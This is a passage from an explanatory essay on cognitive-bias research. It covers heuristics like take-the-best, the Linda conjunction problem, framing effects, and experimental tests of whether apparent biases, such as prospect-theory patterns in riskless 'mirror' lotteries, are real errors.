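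(squared error on known cases) + θ × (sum of squared weights).

This is equivalent to starting with a belief that the weights are close to zero, with a larger θ representing a stronger belief. Parpart and colleagues also assumed that the person knows which way each cue points, for instance that a higher league position can only make a team more likely to win. As the prior belief becomes infinitely strong, all the weights shrink towards zero but become equal in size relative to one another. Only their relative sizes affect a choice between two options, so the person ends up tallying, or counting the cues on each side.

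To derive take-the-best, they used another prior, which suppresses information from the data about correlations between cues. When this prior is infinitely strong, each cue's weight reflects only its own validity. The rule that the strongest cue alone determines the choice does not follow from the prior, so they had to add it as an assumption.

A prior of moderate strength predicted better than either extreme in all 20 datasets, whether the sample was small or large. The baker also does best with a moderate adjustment. With eight records, her expected squared error is 125 if she takes the recorded difference between dry and wet days at face value, 116.5 if she ignores it, and 115.5 if she adjusts her forecasts by about a quarter of it.

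Parpart and colleagues also found that regression beat tallying when both started with the correct direction for every cue. This suggests that regression lost to tallying in earlier comparisons largely because, in small samples, it sometimes estimated the wrong direction for a cue.

These findings refute the claim that ignoring information is the best policy. They are weaker evidence against the claim that people do well to use heuristics, because the baker can calculate the ideal adjustments only if she knows the true averages. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain can make such adjustments or uses heuristics to approximate them with less computation.

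### Small worlds and large ones

In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) argues that the standard theory of rational choice applies only in "small worlds" such as roulette, where a person knows every possible future state and every consequence of her actions. Elsewhere, he thinks people need heuristics, either because they can't foresee everything that might happen or because nobody can calculate the best answer. For example, someone who wants the shortest round trip through 10 towns has 181,440 routes to compare. With 61 towns, there are more routes than the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

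He no longer presents the two kinds of rationality as opposed. He now describes ecological rationality as also covering the conditions in which formal methods work best. Bayes' rule, for instance, needs a stable world in which the past provides reliable priors. He had already granted in 2016 that heuristics are a worse strategy than finely tuned models when people can calculate the risks.

The contests with cities and houses support only part of this view. Researchers typically divide one dataset at random, so the new cases resemble the old ones and nothing unforeseen can happen. Heuristics win these contests because the samples are small, and a suitable prior can also solve that problem. The customer and investment studies are better evidence about a changing world because they used past data to predict later events. Gigerenzer also cites work with the Bank of England, whose economists helped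 design short decision trees to predict bank failures. They had found that simple rules could beat complex ones when data were scarce and extreme losses were fairly common.

### The quarrel with Kahneman and Tversky

Gigerenzer's dispute with Kahneman and Tversky peaked in Psychological Review in 1996. He had accused them of imposing a narrow view of probability on questions, such as the Linda problem, that people could reasonably read in other ways. By Gigerenzer's account, they defended their norms, called his position "normative agnosticism" and continued to insist that the flaw was in people's minds.

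Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a heuristic. Take-the-best gives a definite answer about which of two cities is larger whenever they differ on a known cue, so researchers can check whether people give that answer. Representativeness, the idea that people judge probability by resemblance, is much vaguer. Tversky and Kahneman used it to explain why gamblers expect a run of reds to end, while Gilovich and his colleagues used it to explain why fans expect a run of hits to continue. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that a term that can account for opposite beliefs doesn't explain either one.

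Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers don't have to define representativeness in advance because they can measure it, as they can measure similarity. They added that it would be unwise for psychology to rely mainly on detailed models of mental processes to make progress. Their point about measurement is partly fair. Researchers could ask some people how closely a sketch resembles a typical engineer and others how likely the person is to be one, then check whether the first answers predict the second. But such measurements don't support an explanation chosen after the result is known, as in the case of streaks.

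### How many people use take-the-best

A precise model of a heuristic can still describe people poorly. Chater and colleagues reviewed the early experiments and found mixed results. In 2000, Arndt Bröder taught participants how valid each cue was and then gave them choices in which less valid cues either agreed or disagreed with the best one. People who use take-the-best should ignore the less valid cues, but on average these cues substantially affected participants' choices. When Bröder analysed individuals, he found that 28 percent of participants in one study and 53 percent in another behaved roughly as take-the-best or a similar rule predicts.

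Ben Newell and David Shanks made participants pay for each piece of information about two shares before choosing one. Someone using take-the-best would stop buying at the first cue that distinguished the shares. Most people bought far more, while some bought too little and often guessed. Few followed the heuristic closely, although the conditions seemed to suit it. In a more natural setting, a heuristic closely related to take-the-best best described how a substantial minority of English magistrates made bail decisions. Chater and colleagues concluded that take-the-best may be one of several strategies that people use, but isn't a universal one.

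Take-the-best is also harder to use than its three rules suggest, because a person must first learn the order of the cues. Working out that order from all 83 German cities would take 30,627 checks, with nine cues for each of 3,403 pairs. A person could instead use a rough order learned from a few cities or from other people, but the heuristic might then be less accurate.

### From a good rule to a particular choice

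A contest between strategies can show that a rule gives the right answer more often than particular alternatives, given a certain amount of data and certain cues. This is a good defence against the charge that ignoring information is always irrational. It doesn't show that a woman who picks City A has reasoned well, because we can't tell from her answer alone how she chose. She may have used take-the-best, considered all nine cues and decided that the second outweighed the rest, or picked the city for an unrelated reason, such as having family there.

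Researchers also disagree about whether success is enough to make her choice rational. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2012), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, argue that studying which heuristics work can provide norms of good reasoning. Chater and Oaksford (2000), in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, object that if only results mattered, a mind that reasons well would not clearly differ from a stomach that digests well. They think formal theories such as probability are still needed to explain why a successful way of thinking succeeds. Both sides could accept the airline's nine-month rule, since its record is a reason to use it and the small variance of a fixed limit helps explain that record.

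Even if both arguments hold, a manager could still go wrong by copying the rule without thinking about her own customers. If she sold Christmas decorations, she would assume every autumn that nearly all her customers had left for good, just before they came back.

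## When participants answer a different question

The airline's managers and the professors who tested their rule agreed that the question was whether a customer would buy again. In laboratory studies, participants have to work out what a psychologist wants to know from a sentence or two, and they may answer a different question from the one she meant. She may then mark a sensible answer as an error. Critics have made this argument most strongly about the Linda problem and experiments on wording, such as "half full" and "half empty".

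### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which statement was more probable:

- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

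Eighty-five percent chose the second. This breaks the conjunction rule, which holds that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and 4 of those 5 are feminists, the probability that she is a bank teller is 5 percent and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 4 percent. Linda's history can change these numbers, but it can't make the second higher than the first.

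Tversky and Kahneman attributed these answers to representativeness. When they asked other students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, 85 percent ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

### "Bank teller" as "not a feminist"

Someone who sees the two statements side by side may take the first to mean that Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. In the example, only 1 woman in 100 fits that reading, while 4 are feminist bank tellers, so the popular answer would be right.

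Tversky and Kahneman considered this reading and tried to prevent it. They first had 119 students rate the likelihood of each statement from 1 to 9, which gave the students no reason to treat the statements as alternatives, and 82 percent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When they then changed the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, the figure fell to 57 percent.

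They also gave doctors a similar task. One problem described a patient with blood clots in her lung. The options included partial paralysis, an unusual symptom in such cases, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical one. Across five problems, an average of 91 percent of the doctors ranked the pair of symptoms above the unusual symptom alone. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had taken each symptom to be one of those the patient had, not the only one, so a different reading of the options does not explain these doctors' rankings.

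In 2004, Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson found a neater way to rule out the possibility that participants read "blond hair" as "blond hair without blue eyes". They asked which was most probable for a randomly chosen Scandinavian: blond hair, blond hair and blue eyes, or blond hair without blue eyes. Because the third option was listed separately, participants had no reason to read the first that way. Many still chose blond hair and blue eyes.

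### "Probable" as "plausible"

The other word that participants may interpret differently from researchers is "probable". In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that listeners assume what a speaker says is relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, logic alone determines which statement about Linda is more probable, and the sketch of her is irrelevant. Participants who assume that the sketch is relevant will look for a question that it helps to answer, such as which statement is more plausible.

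Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain the German word for "probability" to an imaginary foreigner. Fifteen students had broken the conjunction rule, and 12 of those gave no mathematical meaning. They may not have read the word mathematically in the problem either, but they explained it after answering and may have been justifying themselves. Their most common paraphrase was also "possibility", which does little to explain their answers, because a feminist bank teller is no more possible than a bank teller.

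A better experiment gave participants a separate use for the sketch by first asking them to rate how typical Linda was of each group. Repeating that ranking would then have been a pointless answer to the probability question that followed. Their error rate on the probability question was 59 percent, compared with 88 percent for people who had not rated typicality. Among participants who thought aloud, the rates were 27 percent with the typicality rating and 82 percent without it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer have no explanation for this larger drop, and each condition had fewer than 25 people.

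Asking for counts had the strongest effect. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 participants broke the conjunction rule in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. The error rate is typically about 70 percentage points higher when people rank probabilities. The researchers attribute a little under half of this difference to the form of the answer, because people make fewer errors when they give numbers than when they rank. They attribute the rest to the word "probability." To support this, they described the same 200 women, said that Linda was one of them, drawn at random, and asked for numerical probabilities instead of counts. The error rate was 67 percent.

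But counting may instead help by making it easier to see that one group contains the other, as Tversky and Kahneman thought. A result from their 1983 article favours this view. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent gave the second a higher figure, compared with only 25 percent when the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description. Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves class "percentage" as a mathematical term, so an ambiguous word can't explain why so many people went wrong with percentages or why counts helped.

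### Betting on Linda

Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable." When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement they would choose if they could win $10 by betting on it, 56 percent chose the feminist bank teller. That is 29 percentage points below the original result, so the word might account for about a third of the error. It might account for less, because betting also draws attention to the cases in which one statement wins and the other loses.

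The money in that question was imaginary, but in another experiment 125 students played for a real $25. The experimenters would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and each student picked a sequence that would win if it appeared in the results. Sixty-five percent preferred GRGRRR to RGRRR, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can win only when the shorter one does too. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the students may have thought only the numbers of greens and reds mattered. That would make GRGRRR the better choice, because the probability of exactly two greens in six rolls is 8.2 percent, while that of exactly one green in five is 4.1 percent. However, the instructions said that the chosen sequence had to appear on successive rolls.

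In 2004, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson ran a betting study that also discouraged people from reading "A" as "A and not B", but participants still often violated the conjunction rule. Misunderstanding therefore explains a substantial part of the Linda result, perhaps a third, judging by the "whether or not" wording and the bet. Stating the problem in counts reduced the error much more but, as with the gynaecologists, this shows only that people can learn to avoid it.

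### Correct reasoning with a noisy memory

In *Surprisingly Rational* (2014), Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people answer the intended question, and by a correct method, but make random errors along the way. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling examples and counting those that fit. Each time she checks an example, she has a chance *d*, less than one half, of misreading it. If the true share is *p*, her average estimate is

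(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

The errors pull her estimates towards 50 percent, much as regression toward the mean would.

Suppose a participant recalls 100 women like Linda, of whom 5 are bank tellers and 4 are feminist bank tellers, and has a 20 percent chance of misreading each one. Her estimates will average 23 percent for bank tellers and 22.4 percent for feminist bank tellers. Each has a standard deviation of 4 points, so if she checks her memory afresh for each question, the second estimate will be higher about 42 percent of the time. If 50 of the women were bank tellers and only 10 were feminist bank tellers, the averages would be 50 and 26 percent, and the second estimate would almost never be higher.

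Random error also fits another of Tversky and Kahneman's results. In their study, 58 percent of students ranked "Mr. F. has had a heart attack and is over 55" as more probable than "Mr. F. has had a heart attack". The figure fell to 29 percent when the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G. Most men who have had heart attacks are older, so the two statements are much closer in probability when both are only about Mr. F., and random errors should reverse their order more often.

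If people misread examples at the same rate for every question, however, the model can hardly produce more than 50 percent wrong answers, and the Linda problem produced 85 percent. Costello and Watts therefore assume that people misread examples slightly more often when checking for two things at once. In this example, raising the rate from 20 to 28 percent for feminist bank tellers would produce the 85 percent, but a researcher who can choose the rate after seeing the data can fit almost any result.

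The model is more testable when it predicts how several estimates will add up. Here are the average estimates of someone who misreads 20 percent of the days she recalls:

| Weather | True share of days | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 30% | 38% |
| Wind | 50% | 50% |
| Rain and wind | 20% | 32% |
| Rain or wind or both | 60% | 56% |
| Rain without wind | 10% | 26% |

By the laws of probability, "rain" plus "wind" should equal "rain and wind" plus "rain or wind or both". Her estimates fit this law because the errors cancel, leaving both sums at 88. But "rain and wind" plus "rain without wind" should equal "rain", and her estimates for those two add up to 58, while her estimate for "rain" is 38. The 20-point gap equals her error rate. Neither representativeness nor a misread "probable" gives any reason to expect people to obey the first law on average and break the second.

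Costello and Watts asked students about weather and found both patterns, along with many conjunction errors. The first pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging can also produce it. A student who averaged their estimates for rain and wind and got 40 percent would give that answer for both "rain and wind" and "rain or wind", and the two answers would add up to the right total. The second pattern is a better test, because averaging would always produce a gap of 50 points.

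The strongest evidence against random error comes from an experiment that Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo published in 2013. They told participants that a person had a degree in violin performance, then asked whether this person was more likely to be an expert mountaineer, a mountaineer who gives music lessons or a mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Nearly everyone owns an umbrella, so that option is almost as probable as "mountaineer" alone, and random error should produce more mistakes with it than with the music lessons. Yet participants ranked the music lessons option above "mountaineer" alone far more often than they did the umbrella option. They seemed to respond to how strongly the violin degree supported the added detail, which is close to what Tversky and Kahneman had said about Linda. Random error can therefore explain a good share of conjunction errors, but not why people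 make more of them when the added detail fits the description.

### Half full and half empty

The Linda debate is about what participants think the experimenter is asking. In framing studies, participants may also learn something from how the experimenter describes the options. A framing effect occurs when two equivalent descriptions lead to different judgements. People rate ground beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat", and they are more willing to accept a treatment described as having an 80% survival rate than one described as having a 20% mortality rate. These judgements appear to violate description invariance, the norm that equivalent descriptions should receive the same response.

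Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, but speakers don't choose between them at random. If speakers say "half empty" more often when the glass used to be full than when it used to be empty, then by Bayes' rule, a listener who hears "half empty" should think it more likely that the glass used to be full.

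In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment that tested speakers with dice. Each participant rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, while others had the reverse, and the researchers had secretly weighted them so that unexpected results were common. When black and white each came up three times, 83 percent of people with a mostly white die reported how often it had landed on black, compared with 36 percent of those with a mostly black die. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

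Suppose a listener knows that each colour came up three times and thinks the two dice are equally likely. If she hears "black three times out of six", the chance that the die was mostly white is 83/(83 + 36), or 70 percent. If she hears "white three times out of six", it is 17/(17 + 64), or 21 percent. The two reports are logically equivalent but give her very different evidence about the die.

To test listeners, the researchers gave people a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants chose the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Versions with quarters instead of halves gave the same result, and questionnaires suggested that people had not guessed what the experiment was about.

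Wording can also reveal a speaker's opinion. Earlier researchers had found that people gave a research team a larger budget after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to describe either a brilliant team or a hopeless one with the same success rate. Participants were much more likely to mention successes when describing the brilliant team, so a manager who hears about a team's successes has some reason to give it a larger budget.

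Similarly, "25% fat" may suggest that the beef is fattier than most. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the traditional explanation, that "lean" simply has more pleasant associations. Both explanations predict the same preference, but they differ on when it should disappear. Leong (2018) found that when speaker and listener were competing, speakers stopped choosing words based on what was normal and listeners stopped drawing the inference. An effect of association alone would be less likely to depend on the speaker's motives. Shoppers may need the same caution, since a butcher who wants to sell his beef will call it lean whether or not it is leaner than usual.

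For descriptions of a single quantity, then, the argument removes the bias label, but the effect remains just as large. The argument justifies the direction of people's judgements, but Sher and McKenzie don't claim that it justifies their size. To test that, researchers would have to measure how much leaner "75% lean" beef usually is than "25% fat" beef, and compare the difference with people's ratings. In the experiments, researchers assign the wording at random, so it carries no information, but participants have no way of knowing that.

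### Six hundred lives

The best-known framing result is much harder to explain this way. In Tversky and Kahneman's Asian disease problem, an outbreak threatens to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people will die under the first and there is a one-third chance that nobody will die under the second, most people prefer the second.

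Sher and McKenzie asked people which programme they preferred and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81 percent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. So "200 people will be saved" hints at a recommendation. But participants usually described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whereas the original problem uses the same terms for both programmes. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, acknowledge that nobody has shown why a speaker who uses "saved" for both options would be recommending the certain one.

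Other critics say that the options are not equivalent. David Mandel argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain programme better than the experimenter intended. When Anton Kühberger stated the certain outcome in full, adding that 400 people would not be saved, the framing effect vanished. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that ambiguity explains the entire effect, because similar effects occur with gambles for money, where "at least" is an unnatural reading of a stated sum.

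Kahneman thought participants themselves should decide whether the two versions were the same, and wrote that people who showed framing effects wished they could avoid them. He and Tversky offered only anecdotes as evidence. In Deborah Frisch's two experiments, 69 and 47 percent of people who had answered the two versions differently said they should have treated them alike. In a newer experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, 71 percent of participants chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 55 percent when they read about deaths. On average, participants rated it slightly reasonable to answer the two versions differently, and arguments for and against doing so barely changed their ratings. Gigerenzer adds that a search through hundreds of framing studies found little evidence that sensitivity to wording leaves people worse off.

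McKenzie and colleagues also offer a defence that doesn't depend on information. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price, and may likewise have no settled preference between 200 certain survivors and a one-third chance of 600. If neither programme is better by her own values, she makes no mistake by choosing one today and the other tomorrow. This is a fair reply to the claim that one of her choices must be wrong, but it doesn't explain why people tend to choose the certain programme when the options are described with "saved" and the gamble when they are described with "die".

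## Tests that separate real errors from mistaken labels

People who disagree about a bias label can argue indefinitely over what a participant might have meant or wanted unless further evidence settles it. Researchers have several tests that supply such evidence. A bias label makes four claims, about behaviour, measurement, the norm and the person's situation. Each test checks only some of them, so a label can pass one test and still be wrong.

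### Repeating the experiment

Replication mainly checks the claim about behaviour. One example is prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. In one of its founding results, 80 percent of people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Economists call this change in preference the common ratio effect.

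The switch violates expected utility theory, the usual norm for risky choices. Dividing both chances by four is like adding a preliminary draw that leaves a person with nothing three times in four, whatever she chose. That draw should not affect which option she wants if she gets past it.

In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated 94 percent of the results, though some effects were smaller than in the original. This leaves little doubt that people make the choices reported in 1979. But the replication can't show that those choices are mistakes, because people everywhere might share a reasonable dislike of turning down a sure thing and ending up with nothing. A replication that uses the same questions also repeats any flaw in the original measurement.

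### Simulating people who have no bias

A researcher can check a measurement by running the same analysis on simulated people who are programmed to be unbiased. If they seem biased too, the analysis is flawed. Izuma and Murayama did this for the free-choice experiment, and the simulated people seemed to change their tastes even though the simulation kept those tastes fixed.

The same exercise would have worked for the hot hand. Suppose that in 1985 someone had simulated 25 steady 50 percent shooters taking 100 shots each. Their expected shooting percentage is 8 points lower after hits than after misses. One run would not have been enough to reveal this, because with a standard error like the real study's 4.7 points, it could easily give a difference anywhere from −17 to +1. The average of a hundred runs would usually be within a point of −8, which would have shown that the real players should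 be compared with −8 rather than zero.

A simulation can't show whether the norm is right, and it is only as good as its assumptions about the people it simulates. The random test-takers in one simulation of the Dunning-Kruger effect had no knowledge of their own skill, so they were a poor model of people who assess themselves well.

### Changing the situation

If a habit is a sensible response to some feature of people's surroundings, it should change when that feature does. In their marshmallow experiment, Celeste Kidd and colleagues randomly assigned children to a reliable or an unreliable adult. Nine of the 14 children with the reliable adult waited the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the 14 with the unreliable adult. A fixed lack of self-control would not produce this difference.

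This is good evidence that the children were taking the adult's reliability into account, though some may have just been annoyed with her. It doesn't show that they waited for the right length of time, because they could have adjusted in the right direction but by far too much or too little.

The test is at least as useful when behaviour stays the same as when it changes. Koehler and James made it impossible for people to profit from a pattern, and many still matched probabilities, which is evidence that pattern search does not fully explain probability matching.

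### Raising the stakes

Participants who earn a few cents for a right answer may not bother to think. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested this possibility in *Cognitive Biases* by offering 1,236 college students in Nairobi either no incentives, ordinary laboratory payments, or payments a hundred times larger, worth more than a month's income.

The experiments covered four biases: neglecting base rates, anchoring, relying on a quick intuitive answer, and failing to think through the consequences of each possible case. When the stakes were very high, students took 40 percent longer to respond, so they were evidently trying harder, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. The largest gains came from relying less on intuition, and Enke and colleagues found no task in which high stakes came close to removing the bias.

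These results make carelessness a poor explanation for the four biases. They don't rule out misunderstanding, because a participant who has misread a question will work harder on the wrong one. Paying participants also can't show whether the norm is mistaken, because the experimenter uses that norm to decide which answers earn money.

### Comparing people by ability

Keith Stanovich and Richard West argued that differences between people can help identify the right norm. If a problem has a correct answer that is hard to find, people who reason well should find it more often. If they don't, the answer the experimenter treats as correct may be wrong.

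In one study, 121 of 150 students given the Linda problem judged the feminist bank teller more probable than the bank teller. Their average SAT score was 82 points lower than that of the 29 who obeyed the conjunction rule, which supports using that rule as the norm. On some base-rate problems, however, students who followed Bayes' rule had SAT scores no higher than the rest, which is a reason to re-examine how participants understood those questions.

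As with probability matching, comparing high and low scorers can't show whether a response is a real error, because high scorers may just be better at guessing what the experimenter wants. They have also had more teaching in the accepted norms, so they may follow a norm even if it is wrong.

### Showing people the rule

The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed letting the person who made a choice judge whether it was an error. In his definition, behaviour is irrational for someone if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Slovic and Tversky had tried something similar in 1974. They gave people choices in which people often break a rule of expected utility theory, along with written arguments for and against that rule. Many still broke the rule after reading a clear case for it.

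*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a result more favourable to the standard norms. Participants first read abstract descriptions of the rules and chose, with money at stake, which ones they wanted their decisions to follow. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider if their choices conflicted with a rule they had picked.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 60 percent of participants picked all six standard rules, and many who then broke a rule revised their choices to fit it. Their original choices were mistakes by their own standards, which no outside norm can establish. But over a third of participants also picked at least one of the control rules, so some people may agree to almost any rule that sounds reasonable.

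*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes this method from a newer one, by Humphrey and Kruse, that confronts participants directly, and describes both as involving some "education" or "preaching". The order may matter, because someone who has just endorsed a rule in the abstract may change a choice to look consistent. People who keep their original choices may have missed the point, or may have understood it and rejected the rule.

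### Taking the risk out of lotteries

Another test removes the feature that supposedly causes a pattern and checks whether the pattern remains. Enke, Graeber and Oprea used this test on "shrunken" payments that involved no delay. The best-known application concerns prospect theory and has led to a dispute about what the test can show.

Prospect theory's most distinctive prediction is the fourfold pattern. People value a small chance of a gain at more than its average payoff and a large chance at less, so they seem to like risk when the chance is small and dislike it when the chance is large. For losses, these attitudes reverse. The theory also describes loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, as when someone refuses an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10.

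Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether these patterns appear even without risk. In one task, participants saw 100 boxes, 90 containing $25 and 10 empty. In the lottery version, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay what was inside. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a "mirror", the experimenter would open every box and pay the average, $22.50. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake that can cost the participant money.

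Participants valued each set of boxes by comparing it with a list of guaranteed amounts that rose in $1 steps. Their valuation was the point where they switched from the boxes to the guaranteed amount. In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, in random order.

The fourfold pattern was about 97 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion about 80 percent as strong. People who showed the combined pattern strongly in one version tended to show it strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). If the pattern came purely from a taste for or against risk, people would show it in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14 percent did. Oprea concluded that the pattern consists largely of mistakes people make when something is hard to value.

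Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, which suggests that the mistakes were not arithmetical. But the results for mirrors and lotteries matched less closely in a further experiment with 113 university students and five times the incentives. The fourfold pattern shrank in both versions and was 82 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, while loss aversion was only 54 percent as strong in mirrors.

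Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa had earlier removed the risk from other tasks. Oprea reports that they found probability matching only about 8 percentage points more common with risk than without it. In a bidding task, removing the risk cut overbidding by 20 points.

### Random answers and confused participants

The test assumes that participants understand that mirrors carry no risk. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75 percent of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25 percent largely valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

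Data Colada adds that 21 percent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as putting a higher value on a 10 percent chance of $25 than on a 90 percent chance, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. Even participants who made no comprehension errors gave incoherent answers more often than people in those studies.

Random answers are a particular problem here because they can imitate prospect theory. Suppose that 80 percent of participants value every mirror correctly, and the rest pick a random amount between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50:

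| Mirror | Correct value | Median valuation | Mean valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $25 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| 90% of $25 | $22.50 | $22.50 | $20.50 |

The means show the familiar pattern for gains although nobody has any special attitude to small or large probabilities.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the critics got their result by switching from means to medians. Among participants with no comprehension errors, mean valuations of mirrors still differed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about three-quarters of the errors went in that direction. But random answers would also err mostly in one direction, as in the example above, where nine in ten amounts between $0 and $25 are above $2.50. The means show that the errors are systematic on average, but not that most participants make them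 or that a mental shortcut produces them.

Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, accepts that careless answers can create the pattern and says that mirrors are meant to measure this behaviour. People who answer carelessly about mirrors probably do so about lotteries too. This is a fair point about the lotteries in the same experiment, but it is less persuasive about earlier research, where far fewer people gave incoherent answers.

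Oprea also argues that the comprehension questions overstate the confusion. The questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each wrong answer before continuing, and the error rate fell sharply from one question to the next. To find out whether confusion lasted into the main task, researchers needed to ask people what they thought they were choosing.

### Asking people what they are choosing

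*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind with more than 4,000 people. In a typical task, a participant chose between a guaranteed sum and a chance of winning $30. The guaranteed sum was $1 above the gamble's average payoff half the time and $1 below it the other half, so someone who cared only about average payoffs would take the guaranteed sum 50 percent of the time. A riskless version of the task replaced the gamble with a fixed payment that participants had to calculate.

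Before each choice, some participants filled in a table stating each option's possible payments and their probabilities. In 12 percent of the riskless tasks, they described at least one option as risky. In those tasks, they chose the "safe" option 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent when they made no such mistake. The apparent risk aversion in riskless tasks therefore came mainly from people who thought the choice involved risk.

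One could object that these tasks displayed the payment as a formula, which spared people the work of setting up the calculation. Bernheim and colleagues therefore ran a version much closer to Oprea's, with 1,200 new participants. Here the riskless payment was the total of all the tickets in a bag, divided by 100. Half of the participants also saw reminders that these tasks involved no risk. These are the percentages of choices for the certain sum:

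| Version | With risk | Without risk |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, table filled in after all choices | 76 | 64 |
| Formula, table filled in before each choice | 74 | 55 |
| Total of all tickets | 78 | 60 |
| Total of all tickets, with reminders | 76 | 53 |
| Total of all tickets, no comprehension errors | 81 | 49 |

Clearer instructions almost eliminated the pattern in riskless tasks but barely changed it in real gambles. In the real gambles, attentive people showed slightly more risk aversion than less attentive people (bottom row). This counts against the idea that people who make comprehension errors are simply inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere, because attentive people would then have shown less risk aversion.

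Bernheim and colleagues studied choices between gains, not valuations or losses, so they have not directly refuted Oprea's results on loss aversion. Participants still made many errors in the riskless tasks, but not consistently in one direction. The study's evidence makes it doubtful that similar behaviour in lotteries and their riskless mirrors reveals a shared mistake, and much of the usual behaviour toward risk seems to be a response to risk itself.

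Behavior that also appears without risk could still be irrational. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, the decision theorist Peter Wakker (2025) accepts that mirrors can produce the same patterns as lotteries but disputes the conclusion drawn from this. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on general principles of perception, such as sensitivity to changes, and expected it to have "normatively unacceptable consequences". Finding the patterns without risk would therefore support their account of the mind. In his shorter reply, Oprea similarly presents his results as evidence for one long-standing interpretation of prospect theory.

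A successful riskless test would have strengthened the bias label by showing that people make the same errors even when the right answer is beyond dispute. But the match largely disappears when people understand the task, so the label again depends on whether expected utility theory is the right norm for someone who dislikes risk.

### Asking people how sure they are

Researchers sometimes treat low confidence as a sign of error. Enke, Graeber and Oprea did this in their work on delay, where people who were sure of their answers discounted almost exponentially. With risky choices, the same test, taken literally, would have the strange implication that the people who took risks were the ones making mistakes. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, those who answered below 50 had chosen the safer option only 43 percent of the time, compared with 78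 percent for the others.

To find out what low confidence meant, the researchers asked 600 new participants to rate eight possible reasons for it. For half of the risky choices made with low confidence, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Only 22 percent had a top-rated reason suggesting a poor decision, such as not understanding the options. That figure was 38 percent in another experiment that used a more precise question from Enke's research.

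A gambler can be unsure of winning but still confident that she was right to bet. Similarly, people who express doubt about a delayed payment may be thinking about what could happen before it arrives, so their doubt is weaker evidence of a mistake than it first seems.

### Labels that have held up

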